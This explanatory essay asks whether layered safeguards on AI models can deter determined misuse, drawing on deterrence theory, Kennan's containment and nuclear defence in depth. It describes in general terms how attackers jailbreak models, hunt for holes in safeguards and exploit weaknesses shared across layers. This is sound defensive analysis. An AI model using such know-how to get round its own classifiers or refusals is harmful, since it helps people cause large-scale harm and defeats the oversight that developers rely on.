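# Can imperfect layered safeguards deter determined misuse?

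## The argument for imperfect safeguards and its five premises

Layered safeguards are the barriers that developers of artificial intelligence place between a powerful model and people who would use it to do harm. Every barrier fails some of the time, as developers openly acknowledge. They release their models anyway because they believe that several imperfect barriers together stop or discourage almost all dangerous misuse. This reasoning draws on two older traditions. One is the engineering principle of defence in depth, which holds that no single barrier should have to hold because others stand behind it. The other is deterrence, a term strategists use for getting an adversary to decide against an act.

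*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to take harmful actions against the developer's wishes. This excludes harm that a system causes by mistake or by knowingly acting against its developer's intent. Developers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about cyberattacks, because the harm could be very large. Twelve companies have published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Such policies typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has to add protection. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level that the company calls Critical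 for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### What the layers do

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary developer that uses the safeguards they expect leading companies to use.

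Before anyone can send a request, the developer checks their identity, a process banks call "know your customer". These checks matter most after the developer bans someone, because that person will find it hard to open a second account and may attract suspicion by trying. An input classifier, which is a smaller AI system, screens incoming requests for dangerous content, rejecting and logging any that it flags. The remaining requests reach the main model, which has undergone refusal training to teach it to decline requests that could help someone cause large-scale harm. If the model answers such a request anyway, an output classifier examines the request and answer together and can block the answer before the user sees it.

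A classifier that catches more attackers also blocks more honest users, so someone has to choose how strict to make it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes deliberately setting the classifiers on its Fable 5 model to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. It calls these needless refusals a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then gets help with harmless requests but is still blocked from the dangerous ones.

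The remaining layers work over days rather than seconds. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the record looks bad enough, a staff member reviews it and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also runs a bug bounty that pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and it buys such methods on the black market when the price drops to what an amateur might pay. It adds the newly found methods to the training data and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. The bounty depends on outsiders having somewhere to report, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers must give external researchers effective channels if they want to find weaknesses at scale.

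Some developers also take the cruder step of keeping the most dangerous abilities from the public. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Anthropic released one underlying model as both Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners.

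Developers have tried to build models that lack dangerous knowledge by filtering training data and by "unlearning", which means erasing particular abilities after training. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, lists the difficulties. Knowledge about pathogens that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines. A model can piece together a dangerous answer from harmless material. Modest further training on a small dataset may restore what unlearning removed.

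Nearly all of these layers depend on the developer running the model on its own computers and giving users access through accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it privately, with no classifier in front of it and no account to ban. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the new owner can train it further, and the developer cannot enforce any rules or recall the model. Testing by the safety company Gray Swan found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

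### Jailbreaks, and why breadth matters

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single answer or kind of task, while a universal jailbreak works for most requests in a dangerous field. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as a procedure, automatic or trivial to carry out by hand, that converts any question into an input to which the model responds as it would without safeguards.

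The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because most ways of causing very large harm take many steps. Someone building a weapon with only narrow jailbreaks has to find a new one at each stage, which takes time and risks detection each time. A universal jailbreak only has to be found once, and attackers may not have to find it themselves, because a curious user can publish one. Accordingly, when Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it aimed them at universal jailbreaks and at extended, end-to-end help with weapons work. It said the measures did not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

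Breadth matters little if the attacker could have had the same help anyway. The measure that matters is uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of causing harm above what other available means would give. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, from July 2026, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find it, the uplift would have been large. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum has since drafted its own scale, which uses the same moving baseline and also makes the gain over existing tools the most important dimension.

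Clymer and colleagues turn this into a subtraction. If $R$ stands for the expected harm per year, then

$$\text{uplift} = R(\text{model released with safeguards}) - R(\text{no model released}).$$

By this measure, a developer is responsible only for the harm its model adds beyond what attackers could do without it.

No developer quoted here promises to eliminate jailbreaks. *Redeploying Fable 5* calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to them, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic suspects the same is true for every provider in the industry. In ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, the policy writer Ben Hayum explains that training gives a model an approximate statistical boundary between the inputs it will help with and those it will refuse. Some inputs therefore fall on the wrong side, and attackers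 search for them. Developers can train the model on the ones they discover, but this moves the boundary without making it exact. Hayum quotes Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, a leading researcher on such attacks: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

Hayum concludes from this that if perfect protection is out of reach, the defender should aim to make an attack so difficult, expensive or risky that adversaries either avoid it or fail. Security people reach the same conclusion about buildings and computer networks. He adds, however, that layered AI safeguards raise the difficulty and cost of an attack but not the risk of punishment. Clymer and colleagues, whose imaginary developer reports its worst users to the police, evidently hope to raise that risk somewhat too.

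### The five premises

The argument for releasing a dangerous but guarded model can now be written out as a chain.

1. The layers together stop most attempts at misuse.
2. Stopping most attempts makes whole campaigns likely to fail, because tries cost time and people notice them.
3. Adversaries see this, and enough of them give up.
4. Those who give up do not get the same help elsewhere.
5. The risk that remains is tolerable, even where one success would be catastrophic.

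The first premise concerns single attempts. The pass rate is the share of attempts that get through, and the block rate is the share that are stopped. Anthropic says that no single mechanism protects Fable 5 perfectly, but that the combination makes the model very difficult to misuse. Hayum gives an idealised illustration in which five layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through one attack in 100,000, if the layers fail independently. Published pass rates are higher. OpenAI reports that in its own tests with jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests many companies' models with the same attacks, put the chance of getting help with chemical weapons in one attempt at 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November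 2026.

Safeguards that block most single attempts may still not stop a person who keeps trying, because even a low pass rate adds up over enough attempts. The argument therefore needs a second premise, about campaigns, which are all the attempts that one adversary makes towards one harmful goal. Clymer and colleagues model campaigns of more than two weeks and measure safeguards by how much time they add. The developer records how long paid testers take to get a set of dangerous requests past the safeguards, then adds the delay that account bans would have caused. If evading the safeguards takes longer than the model's help saves, the attacker gains nothing by using the model. This premise also depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that a failed attempt leads the developer to notice the attacker and cut off access. All of this assumes a long campaign. Clymer and colleagues concede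 that their case is difficult to make for threats where a handful of requests could do significant harm, and they leave threats that unfold faster than a developer can respond as an open problem.

Premise 3 moves from what happens to attackers to what they believe. Hayum writes of raising the "actual or perceived burden", and deterrence depends on the perceived burden, because an obstacle can't discourage people who don't know about it. Clymer and colleagues represent the decision to give up as a distribution. Some people would spend a few weeks trying to cause mass harm and others many months, so each added week of effort makes some of them give up. The people in their model are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A determined adversary, meaning someone who will spend a lot of time or money or take large personal risks for one harmful goal, is at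 the far end of that distribution and may or may not be skilled. Shah and colleagues warn that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's testers, and they recommend giving the testers extra advantages to compensate.

Safeguards can thus prevent harm both by defeating campaigns and by deterring people from starting them. If every campaign failed, deterrence would hardly matter. The more campaigns succeed, the more the argument depends on deterrence, but adversaries give up mainly because they expect to fail.

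Giving up on one model prevents harm only if the attacker does not switch to an alternative, as premise 4 assumes. The alternative might be a competitor's model with weaker safeguards, an open-weight model, or tools that involve no AI. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports running the same attacks against four leading models. Two withstood the attacks, and the other two were each broken for less than $300. FAR.AI concludes that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest advanced models within an attacker's reach. When Anthropic found that weaker models from several companies could do what a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had unlocked, it could fairly say that the jailbreak gave attackers little uplift. By the same reasoning, a safeguard does little to hinder attackers if it blocks what other models freely provide.

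Premise 5 says that society can live with the residual risk, which is the expected harm that remains with every safeguard in place. This is partly a value judgement, so no test of a classifier can settle it. Under the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer evaluates whether the residual risk is acceptable. The Forum's companion report, *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), lists the acceptable balance of risks and benefits among the matters its members are still working out, and says that settling it requires inclusive public discussion. Clymer and colleagues define their threshold in terms of expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its size, so a very unlikely event can still exceed the threshold if it would kill enough people.

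### "The attacker needs to succeed only once"

The best-known reply to all this fits in a sentence: the defender must succeed every time, and the attacker only once.

Critics who make this reply can grant that the layers stop most attempts. They deny that this makes campaigns fail, since an attacker can fail ninety-nine times and still succeed on the hundredth. They also deny that the remaining risk is tolerable, because with the worst weapons a single success is a catastrophe, and a long record of blocked attempts does nothing for the victims. If "once" means once on any model, the reply also counts against premise 4, because the attacker needs only one developer to have left a gap. They do not directly dispute that obstacles discourage people, though an adversary who believes the slogan has less reason to give up.

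The slogan works as an objection to premise 2 only if the attacker can keep trying. Defenders of layered safeguards deny this. They argue that each failed attempt takes time and may lose the attacker the account, and that a working jailbreak may stop working within days.

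## What it means to deter: denial, punishment and containment

Deterrence can work because an adversary expects to fail or because he expects that success would not be worth it. *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade*, a paper on military strategy, points out that deterrence is psychological in both cases.

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) brought together two ideas, deterrence and defence, that writers on strategy had long kept apart. According to Kirkus Reviews' review of the book, the weapons that discouraged an attack had served equally well to fight it off until the arrival of the long-range bomber and nuclear weapons. A country could then threaten to destroy an enemy's cities without being able to keep out its army. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy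 during the Cold War*, quotes Snyder's distinction that deterrence works on an enemy's "intentions", while defence reduces the enemy's "capability" to do harm.

Snyder also distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it look unlikely to succeed or not worth the effort or losses involved. In his Cold War setting, this meant having the forces to keep an invader from taking territory. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to harm whoever commits it, which for Snyder meant nuclear retaliation. A classifier that withholds dangerous answers can deter AI misuse by denial, and a developer's readiness to report users to the police can deter it by punishment.

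Denial is more certain than punishment. Yamashita, drawing on an earlier monograph by Snyder, rates punishment as severe but fairly improbable, because a state that retaliates with nuclear weapons invites the same in return. Denial is less severe but nearly certain. With AI, the gap in certainty is wide for a different reason. A classifier runs automatically on every request, whereas punishment requires somebody to notice the user, identify him and bring a case. Snyder thought that nobody could draw an "absolutely sharp distinction" between denial and punishment. An account ban, for example, both hinders the user's next attempt and takes away his account.

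### Deterred or defeated?

Suppose a man asks a model for help with a weapon three times, and he quits after the safeguards block every attempt. The safeguards may have either deterred or defeated him.

The safeguards may have both defended and deterred, at different moments. His three requests failed because a barrier stopped a man who had already decided to try, which is defence. Deterrence concerns the fourth request, which he never sent. If the three failures convinced him that a fourth would fail too, then his intentions changed and the safeguards deterred him from continuing. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, describes a larger-scale version of this process, cumulative deterrence, in which an armed group learns from a state's repeated successes over a long conflict that it is unlikely to win.

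But he could have stopped for other reasons, and the developer's records might look the same. Perhaps the developer banned him and he couldn't open another account, in which case the safeguards defeated him without making him any less willing to try. Perhaps he is looking for a better method and will return later. That is delay, which helps if the developer uses the time to repair the weakness but doesn't by itself prevent the attack. Or perhaps he has moved to another company's model, which is displacement.

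Sin warns against confusing defeat with deterrence and gives an example from counterterrorism. A state kills a terrorist group's bombmaker with a drone, and the group switches from bombs to guns. The state kills a hardline leader the same way, and the remaining leaders begin to consider a different strategy. Each strike's immediate result is one dead terrorist, but whether it deters anyone depends on what the survivors decide.

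This affects the evidence developers can offer. A blocked attack shows that a defence worked, but also that deterrence had failed up to that point, since somebody tried. Developers can count the requests they block, but they have no record of the people whom the safeguards deterred from the outset, because those people never sent a request.

### The attacker's decision

A simple rule makes the choice explicit. An attacker tries if

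$$P \cdot V - C - Q \cdot F > U$$

where $P$ is the chance of success as he perceives it, $V$ is what success is worth to him, $C$ is the cost of trying, $Q$ is the chance of getting caught, $F$ is how much getting caught would hurt him, and $U$ is the value of the best thing he could do instead. Denial lowers $P$ or raises $C$. Punishment raises $Q$ or $F$.

Rules of this kind are common in deterrence theory. Yamashita gives one from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to work when the aggressor believes that $p(C+R) > (1-p)B$. Here $p$ is the probability of retaliation, $C$ and $R$ are the cost and the damage the aggressor would suffer, and $B$ is the benefit of attacking. George's rule has a single probability, so the aggressor either suffers retaliation or gets the benefit, but not both. Someone who misuses an AI system can succeed and still get caught,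 or fail without anyone noticing, so the rule above keeps $P$ and $Q$ separate.

Take an attacker for whom $V = 100$, $C = 5$, $Q = 0.3$, $F = 20$ and $U = 4$. The units are arbitrary and only the proportions matter. The expected cost of getting caught is $0.3 \times 20 = 6$, so he tries only if

$$100P - 5 - 6 > 4, \quad \text{that is, if } P > 0.15.$$

If he tries only once and needs only to get past the safeguards, then safeguards that block 90% of attempts give him a probability of success of $P = 0.10$. Trying is worth $10 - 11 = -1$ to him and the alternative is worth 4, so he chooses the alternative.

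Now let success be worth 1,000 to him and leave everything else alone. He needs $P$ above only 0.015. Blocking 90% still leaves $P$ at 0.10, which makes the attempt worth $100 - 11 = 89$, and he goes ahead. In general the threshold is

$$P^* = \frac{U + C + QF}{V}$$

and it shrinks in proportion as $V$ grows. The most ambitious attackers therefore require the highest block rates. The table adds the case of an attacker who is certain that nobody will catch him.

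| Value of success ($V$) | Chance of getting caught ($Q$) | He tries if $P$ is above | Block rate needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 85% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.009 | 99.1% |

In the second row, blocking 90% deterred the first attacker only because he also ran some risk of getting caught. Without that risk he tries, since $10 - 5 = 5$ is more than 4. Even a mild penalty can thus deter a modest attacker when blocking alone would not. To deter the ambitious attacker with a block rate of 90% and a 0.3 chance of getting caught, the penalty $F$ would have to rise from 20 to more than 300.

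The example understates the deterrent effect of safeguards in one respect. $P$ is the chance that the entire plan succeeds, and a large attack rarely requires only an answer from a model. If only one in ten people who got the model's help could complete the remaining steps, blocking 90% would reduce $P$ to 0.01, and even the attacker with $V = 1{,}000$ would stay away. An ambitious plan will also usually cost more than 5. On the other hand, an attacker who can try repeatedly has a higher $P$ than the block rate for one attempt suggests.

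$U$ is the value of what the attacker does instead, which might be giving up or carrying out the same attack with a different model. The attacker drops this attempt in either case, but the harm is prevented only if they give up. If someone makes a better tool freely available, $U$ rises and more people leave the guarded model alone. Its developer would then see fewer attempts at misuse, even though the world would be no safer.

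*How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk* (Taquechel and Lewis, 2012) uses a calculation of this sort to quantify deterrence. It compares what an attack is worth to the attacker before and after the defender invests in security, and derives from this how likely he is to want to attack. Deterrence is the proportional fall in that likelihood, so an investment that cut it from 0.4 to 0.1 would score 0.75. In this calculation, the attacker's intent depends on the defences he faces, whereas conventional risk analysis uses a fixed estimate of intent.

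### Perceived and actual odds

Because $P$ is the attacker's own estimate, the true block rate deters him only to the extent that he knows it. Suppose safeguards stop 99 attackers out of 100, but an attacker with $V = 100$ believes that half get through. He expects $50 - 11 = 39$ from trying, so he tries, and almost certainly fails. Suppose instead that the safeguards stop only half of attackers, but he believes they stop 95%. He now expects $5 - 11 = -6$, so he doesn't try, even though these safeguards are weaker.

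Wasson and Bluesteen (2017), in *Cognitive Defense*, build a strategy on this gap. They think defences almost certainly deter to some degree if adversaries perceive them. They also argue that a defender can discourage attackers by shaping what they notice, for example by making a target look harder to attack than it is. This should work best on less sophisticated attackers, who lack the means to check and tend to settle for the first option that seems good enough, based on casual impressions. Sophisticated groups gather information until their picture of the target is close to the truth.

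A fearsome reputation therefore mostly deters the people who were least likely to succeed. It is also fragile online, because people can test a chatbot's filter by sending it a question, whereas testing an airport scanner means risking arrest. One published jailbreak may change the beliefs of everyone who reads about it, including people who could never have found it themselves.

Deterrence gives developers a reason to advertise their safeguards, but describing in detail how they work helps attackers get around them, which lowers the true block rate. Taquechel and Lewis find that open security deters better than concealed security under specific conditions, but this doesn't show that openness is better in general.

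A developer could compromise by announcing that safeguards exist and how well they perform, while keeping their workings secret. This can backfire, because a published figure deters only people who need a better chance of success than it implies. Suppose attackers read OpenAI's refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and took the remaining 8.5% as their chance of success. The man with $V = 100$ would stay away, but the man with $V = 1{,}000$ would think the attempt worthwhile. If the second man had previously believed that such safeguards never fail, the published figure would have encouraged him. The developer can't solve this by exaggerating, because customers and regulators read the same announcements and need the true numbers.

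### Strategic, operational and tactical deterrence

Deterrence can also succeed to different degrees, depending on how much the attacker gives up. *Understanding the role of deterrence in counterterrorism security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009), a paper from the American research institute RAND, distinguishes strategic, operational and tactical deterrence by denial.

Strategic deterrence means that a person gives up on attacking altogether. Operational deterrence, as Taquechel and Lewis explain it, means that he drops a particular course of action because he thinks it would probably fail or would lose him more than he gains. Tactical deterrence, the narrowest kind, concerns a particular target or attempt. Wasson and Bluesteen place both operational and tactical deterrence after the decision to attack, when, they write, the relevant question is "who will be attacked".

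For AI, strategic deterrence would mean that someone abandons the idea of mass harm. Operational deterrence would mean that he abandons a plan that depends on an AI system's help, and tactical deterrence would mean that he stops trying to get that help from one model. A classifier acts most directly at the tactical level. It also deters at the operational level if every model he could use is about equally well guarded, or if the guarded model is the only one good enough for his purpose. To deter at the strategic level, it would have to leave him with no plan that he still thought worth trying.

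A developer mostly observes the tactical level, although the public cares mostly about the strategic one. Deterring an attack on one target can also increase the danger to another, which the defender may value highly too. Morral and Jackson call this "risk transfer".

Sin makes a related distinction between deterring terrorism as a tactic and deterring it as a strategy. A threat of retaliation may be enough to make a group change its targets or methods. Getting it to give up violence requires offering a better, peaceful alternative, which raises $U$ in the decision rule, and using threats only to support that offer. AI safeguards are poorly suited to this because refusing the man's request doesn't make a peaceful alternative more attractive to him.

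### Two meanings of containment

Deterrence theory imagines an adversary who can decide to stop. Containment, in its political sense, is a policy for living with one who doesn't.

The American diplomat George Kennan set out the doctrine of containment in "The Sources of Soviet Conduct", published in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1947 under the signature "X". Kennan thought that the Soviet leaders were lastingly hostile to the West but had no timetable, and that when they met a barrier they couldn't overcome, they would accept it and press forward somewhere else. He therefore recommended "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment", with the United States answering Soviet pressure wherever it appeared. He did not propose to destroy the Soviet state, but expected that if it could not expand, its own weaknesses would eventually break it up or make it milder.

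Developers who release a model knowing that people will find jailbreaks take a similar approach. They expect attackers to keep trying and to move to whatever gap is open, and they judge themselves by whether they keep up over the years.

Engineers use "containment" to mean limiting how far a failure spreads once it has happened, whereas Kennan's containment keeps a hostile power from advancing. A nuclear reactor's containment building is meant to hold radioactive material that escapes from the reactor. Watertight compartments keep one hole in the hull from sinking a ship. Dividing a computer network into segments keeps an intruder who takes over one machine from automatically controlling the others.

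Some AI safeguards are containment in the engineering sense. If a developer reserves its most dangerous capabilities for a few trusted partners, a jailbreak of the public model does not expose those capabilities. Quick repairs limit how long a new jailbreak remains useful. But information is harder to contain than radioactive steam, because an attacker keeps any dangerous answer the model has already given. Banning the attacker or updating the model can only limit how much more he gets.

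### Anonymous users

All these ideas grew up around opponents with a known identity or machines with known parts. Many of an AI developer's users are strangers.

This weakens punishment most. Wasson and Bluesteen observe that modern adversaries often lack territory, armies, economies "or even identities" to threaten. If nobody can find out who sent a request, $Q$ is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters. Identity checks restore some of the threat, at least against users who don't have someone else's documents. A developer may also be able to deter misuse through the businesses between it and the user. Sin describes indirect deterrence, in which a state pressures a third party that can influence the adversary, as when the United States threatens to hold Iran responsible for what Hezbollah does. Similarly, a developer can identify a company that resells access to its AI model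 and threaten to end its contract, even when the company's customers are anonymous.

Denial works much better than punishment against anonymous users, because a classifier can examine a request without knowing who sent it. Wasson and Bluesteen also expect individuals with few resources to be more sensitive to denial than states or well-organised groups. Such individuals have little that anyone can threaten, but they also have few means of overcoming an obstacle. This claim can be tested against the record of terrorists' choices.

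Snyder treated deterrence as a relation between two blocs, in which the Soviet Union on any given day either invaded or did not. A developer with millions of users deters some would-be attackers and not others, so its success is a matter of degree. Those who still try are the ones who value a successful attack most, fear punishment least or know of a weakness.

The analogy with Kennan's containment holds in that safeguards also need constant attention, but it fails on how the contest ends. Kennan was writing about a single government, whose character he had studied for years and which he expected to change. Anonymous users have no leadership that might mellow, and when some lose interest, new ones take their place. Kennan also assumed that the West could absorb a setback in one place and recover in another, which does not apply to a weapon that kills very many people the first time someone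 uses it.

The engineering analogy has a different flaw, which is that attackers, unlike water flooding a compartment, can adapt. An attacker who gets past one barrier studies what stopped him at the second, and he may share what he learns.

### Does the word still mean anything?

A sceptic may object that the term "deterrence" adds nothing here, because locks, filters, guards and backup plans all make an attack less attractive to some degree. If each of them counts as deterrence, the word means no more than "security".

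Official usage partly supports the objection. The British military doctrine note *JDN 1/19* (2019) states that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from an attack, is "inherently part of deterrence by denial". Sin records that scholars of terrorism similarly broadened denial to include preventing particular actions, strengthening defences and reducing the damage from successful attacks. Others wrote of deterrence by delegitimisation, which tries to undermine a group's standing with the people whose support it needs. Some critics concluded that deterrence was the wrong framework for terrorism.

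Sin replies that the trouble lies in careless application. Anyone who claims to deter should be able to name the level at which they hope to do it, the decision they want the adversary to make and the means of influencing that decision. For barriers, this suggests asking how much good a barrier would do if no attacker ever learned of it. That much is defence or damage control, and only the rest is deterrence. A stockpile of vaccines saves lives whether or not a terrorist has heard of it, but it deters him only if he has heard of it and concludes that an attack would achieve too little.

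John, Dillon and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence*, show that the two parts can have separate values. Their example, with invented numbers, is an airport considering sniffer dogs. Without dogs, the chance of an attack within the year is 10% and the expected loss is $44.3 million. With dogs, the chance of an attack falls to 5%, security staff stop a larger share of the attackers who still come, and the expected loss falls to $8.6 million. The dogs are therefore worth $35.7 million, before subtracting their cost.

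John and colleagues then value each effect of the dogs separately. If the dogs only deterred attackers and caught no additional weapons, they would be worth $28.2 million. If they only caught more weapons and deterred nobody, they would be worth $25.5 million. These figures add up to $53.7 million, well above the true total, because dogs can't catch attackers who have already been deterred. Adding any safeguard's full blocking value to its full deterrent value overstates its worth in the same way. Taquechel and Lewis also count both effects of a security measure, but they multiply them, since fewer people attack and a smaller share of those attacks succeed.

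The two halves of the calculation rest on very different evidence. An airport can test how many hidden weapons its dogs find, just as an AI developer can pay people to attack its safeguards and count how often they succeed. But the number of attackers the dogs deter depends on what those attackers believe about the dogs. John and colleagues conclude that estimating this number accurately will require a better psychology of deterrence that accounts for how real attackers depart from rational calculation.

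## How layers combine, and what repeated attempts do to them

A developer can test how often each of its safeguards fails. Working out how often they all fail together is harder, and nuclear engineers have worked on that problem since the 1940s.

### From trenches to reactors

Defence in depth began as a way of fighting from trenches. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the French and German armies of the First World War used deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to keep an enemy from breaking through. The people responsible for safety at the first plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling and power. They also had a "last ditch" device in case the backup shutdown system failed, which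 would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, wrote that even if failures destroyed a reactor's core, the public would be in no danger unless two more lines of defence also failed (NRC, 2016). In 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied the term "defense in depth" to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. The term stuck, but people have not always used it consistently (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016, *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*).

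The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually called INSAG-10, arranges a nuclear plant's protections in five levels. Each level comes into play if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
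| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Extra measures and accident management |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant |

Early versions of defence in depth had only three levels, the last of which was engineered safety features. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, engineers gave much more attention to what happens when those features fail. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels.

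The five levels serve different purposes. Level 1 is meant to keep anything from going wrong, while level 5 applies once radioactive material has escaped. AI safeguards are less varied. Refusal training, input classifiers and output classifiers are all meant to keep a dangerous answer from reaching the user. The closest equivalent to level 5 is outside the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls it societal resilience, meaning society's ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harm.

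INSAG-10 also has rules against relying on other levels of defence to make up for a weak or missing one. Operators may not keep a plant running without one element of its defences just because several others remain, and accident management cannot excuse a poor design. A developer that tolerated a weak classifier because it could also ban accounts would violate the spirit of both rules.

### Holes that move, and people who look for them

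The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from *Human error*, an article for doctors by the psychologist Reason (2000), which compares defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes continually open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

Some holes appear because staff make mistakes or break rules, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Others come from decisions that designers and managers made long before, such as installing alarms that nobody trusts. Holes of this second kind can go unnoticed for years, but people who look for them can find and fix them before an accident happens.

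Attackers can look for holes in the defences too. They adapt to whatever stops them, and they can wait until a defence is weak. They work at lining up the holes, which in Reason's model line up only by luck.

Attackers act deliberately, which raises a doubt about using probabilities at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, answer that the defender is still uncertain about who will attack, when, and what they will discover, so from the defender's side new kinds of intrusion arrive more or less at random. But once someone has found a hole, intruders may use it intensively until the defender closes it. A pass rate of 1% can describe people who are still searching, but it is badly wrong for someone who has found a method that works.

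### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. Independence is a demanding condition. It means that the second layer stops 90% of the attacks that got past the first, and that the third stops 90% of those that got past both. Yet the survivors are likely to be the better-disguised attacks, which any layer would find harder.

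Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three layers. This is a shared failure. To keep the comparison fair, each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other attacks. If the layers fail independently on those, the share that gets through is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.050.$$

About 5% of attacks now succeed, fifty times as many as before. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, whereas a fourth independent layer would have cut the original 0.1% to 0.01%. Testing one layer at a time would not reveal the difference between the two systems, because every layer in both misses 10% of attacks.

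Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare the two extremes for techniques that keep AI systems from causing harm themselves, and the same arithmetic applies to safeguards against misuse. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, that rises to one in ten, the same as for a single technique.

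Most real systems will lie somewhere between. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, represents this with a dependence factor $f$, which is above 1 when defences tend to fail together. The chance that $n$ layers all fail is then

$$f^{\,n-1}p^n,$$

where $p$ is the chance that one layer fails. With $f = 2$ and $p = 0.1$, three layers let through 0.4% of attacks, four times the independent figure. With five layers the penalty is sixteenfold. Hayum's idealised five layers, which let through one attack in 100,000, would then let through one in 6,250.

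All of these figures apply to an attacker who sends a mix of attacks without knowing which will work. In the shared-weakness example, 5% of the attacks happen to exploit the weakness. An attacker who discovers it will use it every time, so his pass rate is 100%.

Independence also affects what a developer can prove. INSAG-10 observes that when a system has several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can measure directly. Testers can quickly find out whether a classifier misses 10% of attacks. To show with 95% confidence that the entire system lets through less than 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 independent attempts without one success. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates instead is valid only if the layers are independent, which is in doubt.

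### Making layers fail differently

Engineers distinguish between keeping defences apart and making them different. A fire can start a nuclear accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it, so INSAG-10 recommends physical distance between backup systems. Distance does not help if all the backups have the same design fault, so it also recommends diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways.

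Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the 13 root servers that help direct internet traffic. Because the servers are in different places, a local flood or fire is very unlikely to disable them all. If an intruder had to guess a separate password for each, attacking all of them would take about 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if he found a back door common to all 13, attacking the other 12 would take almost no extra effort.

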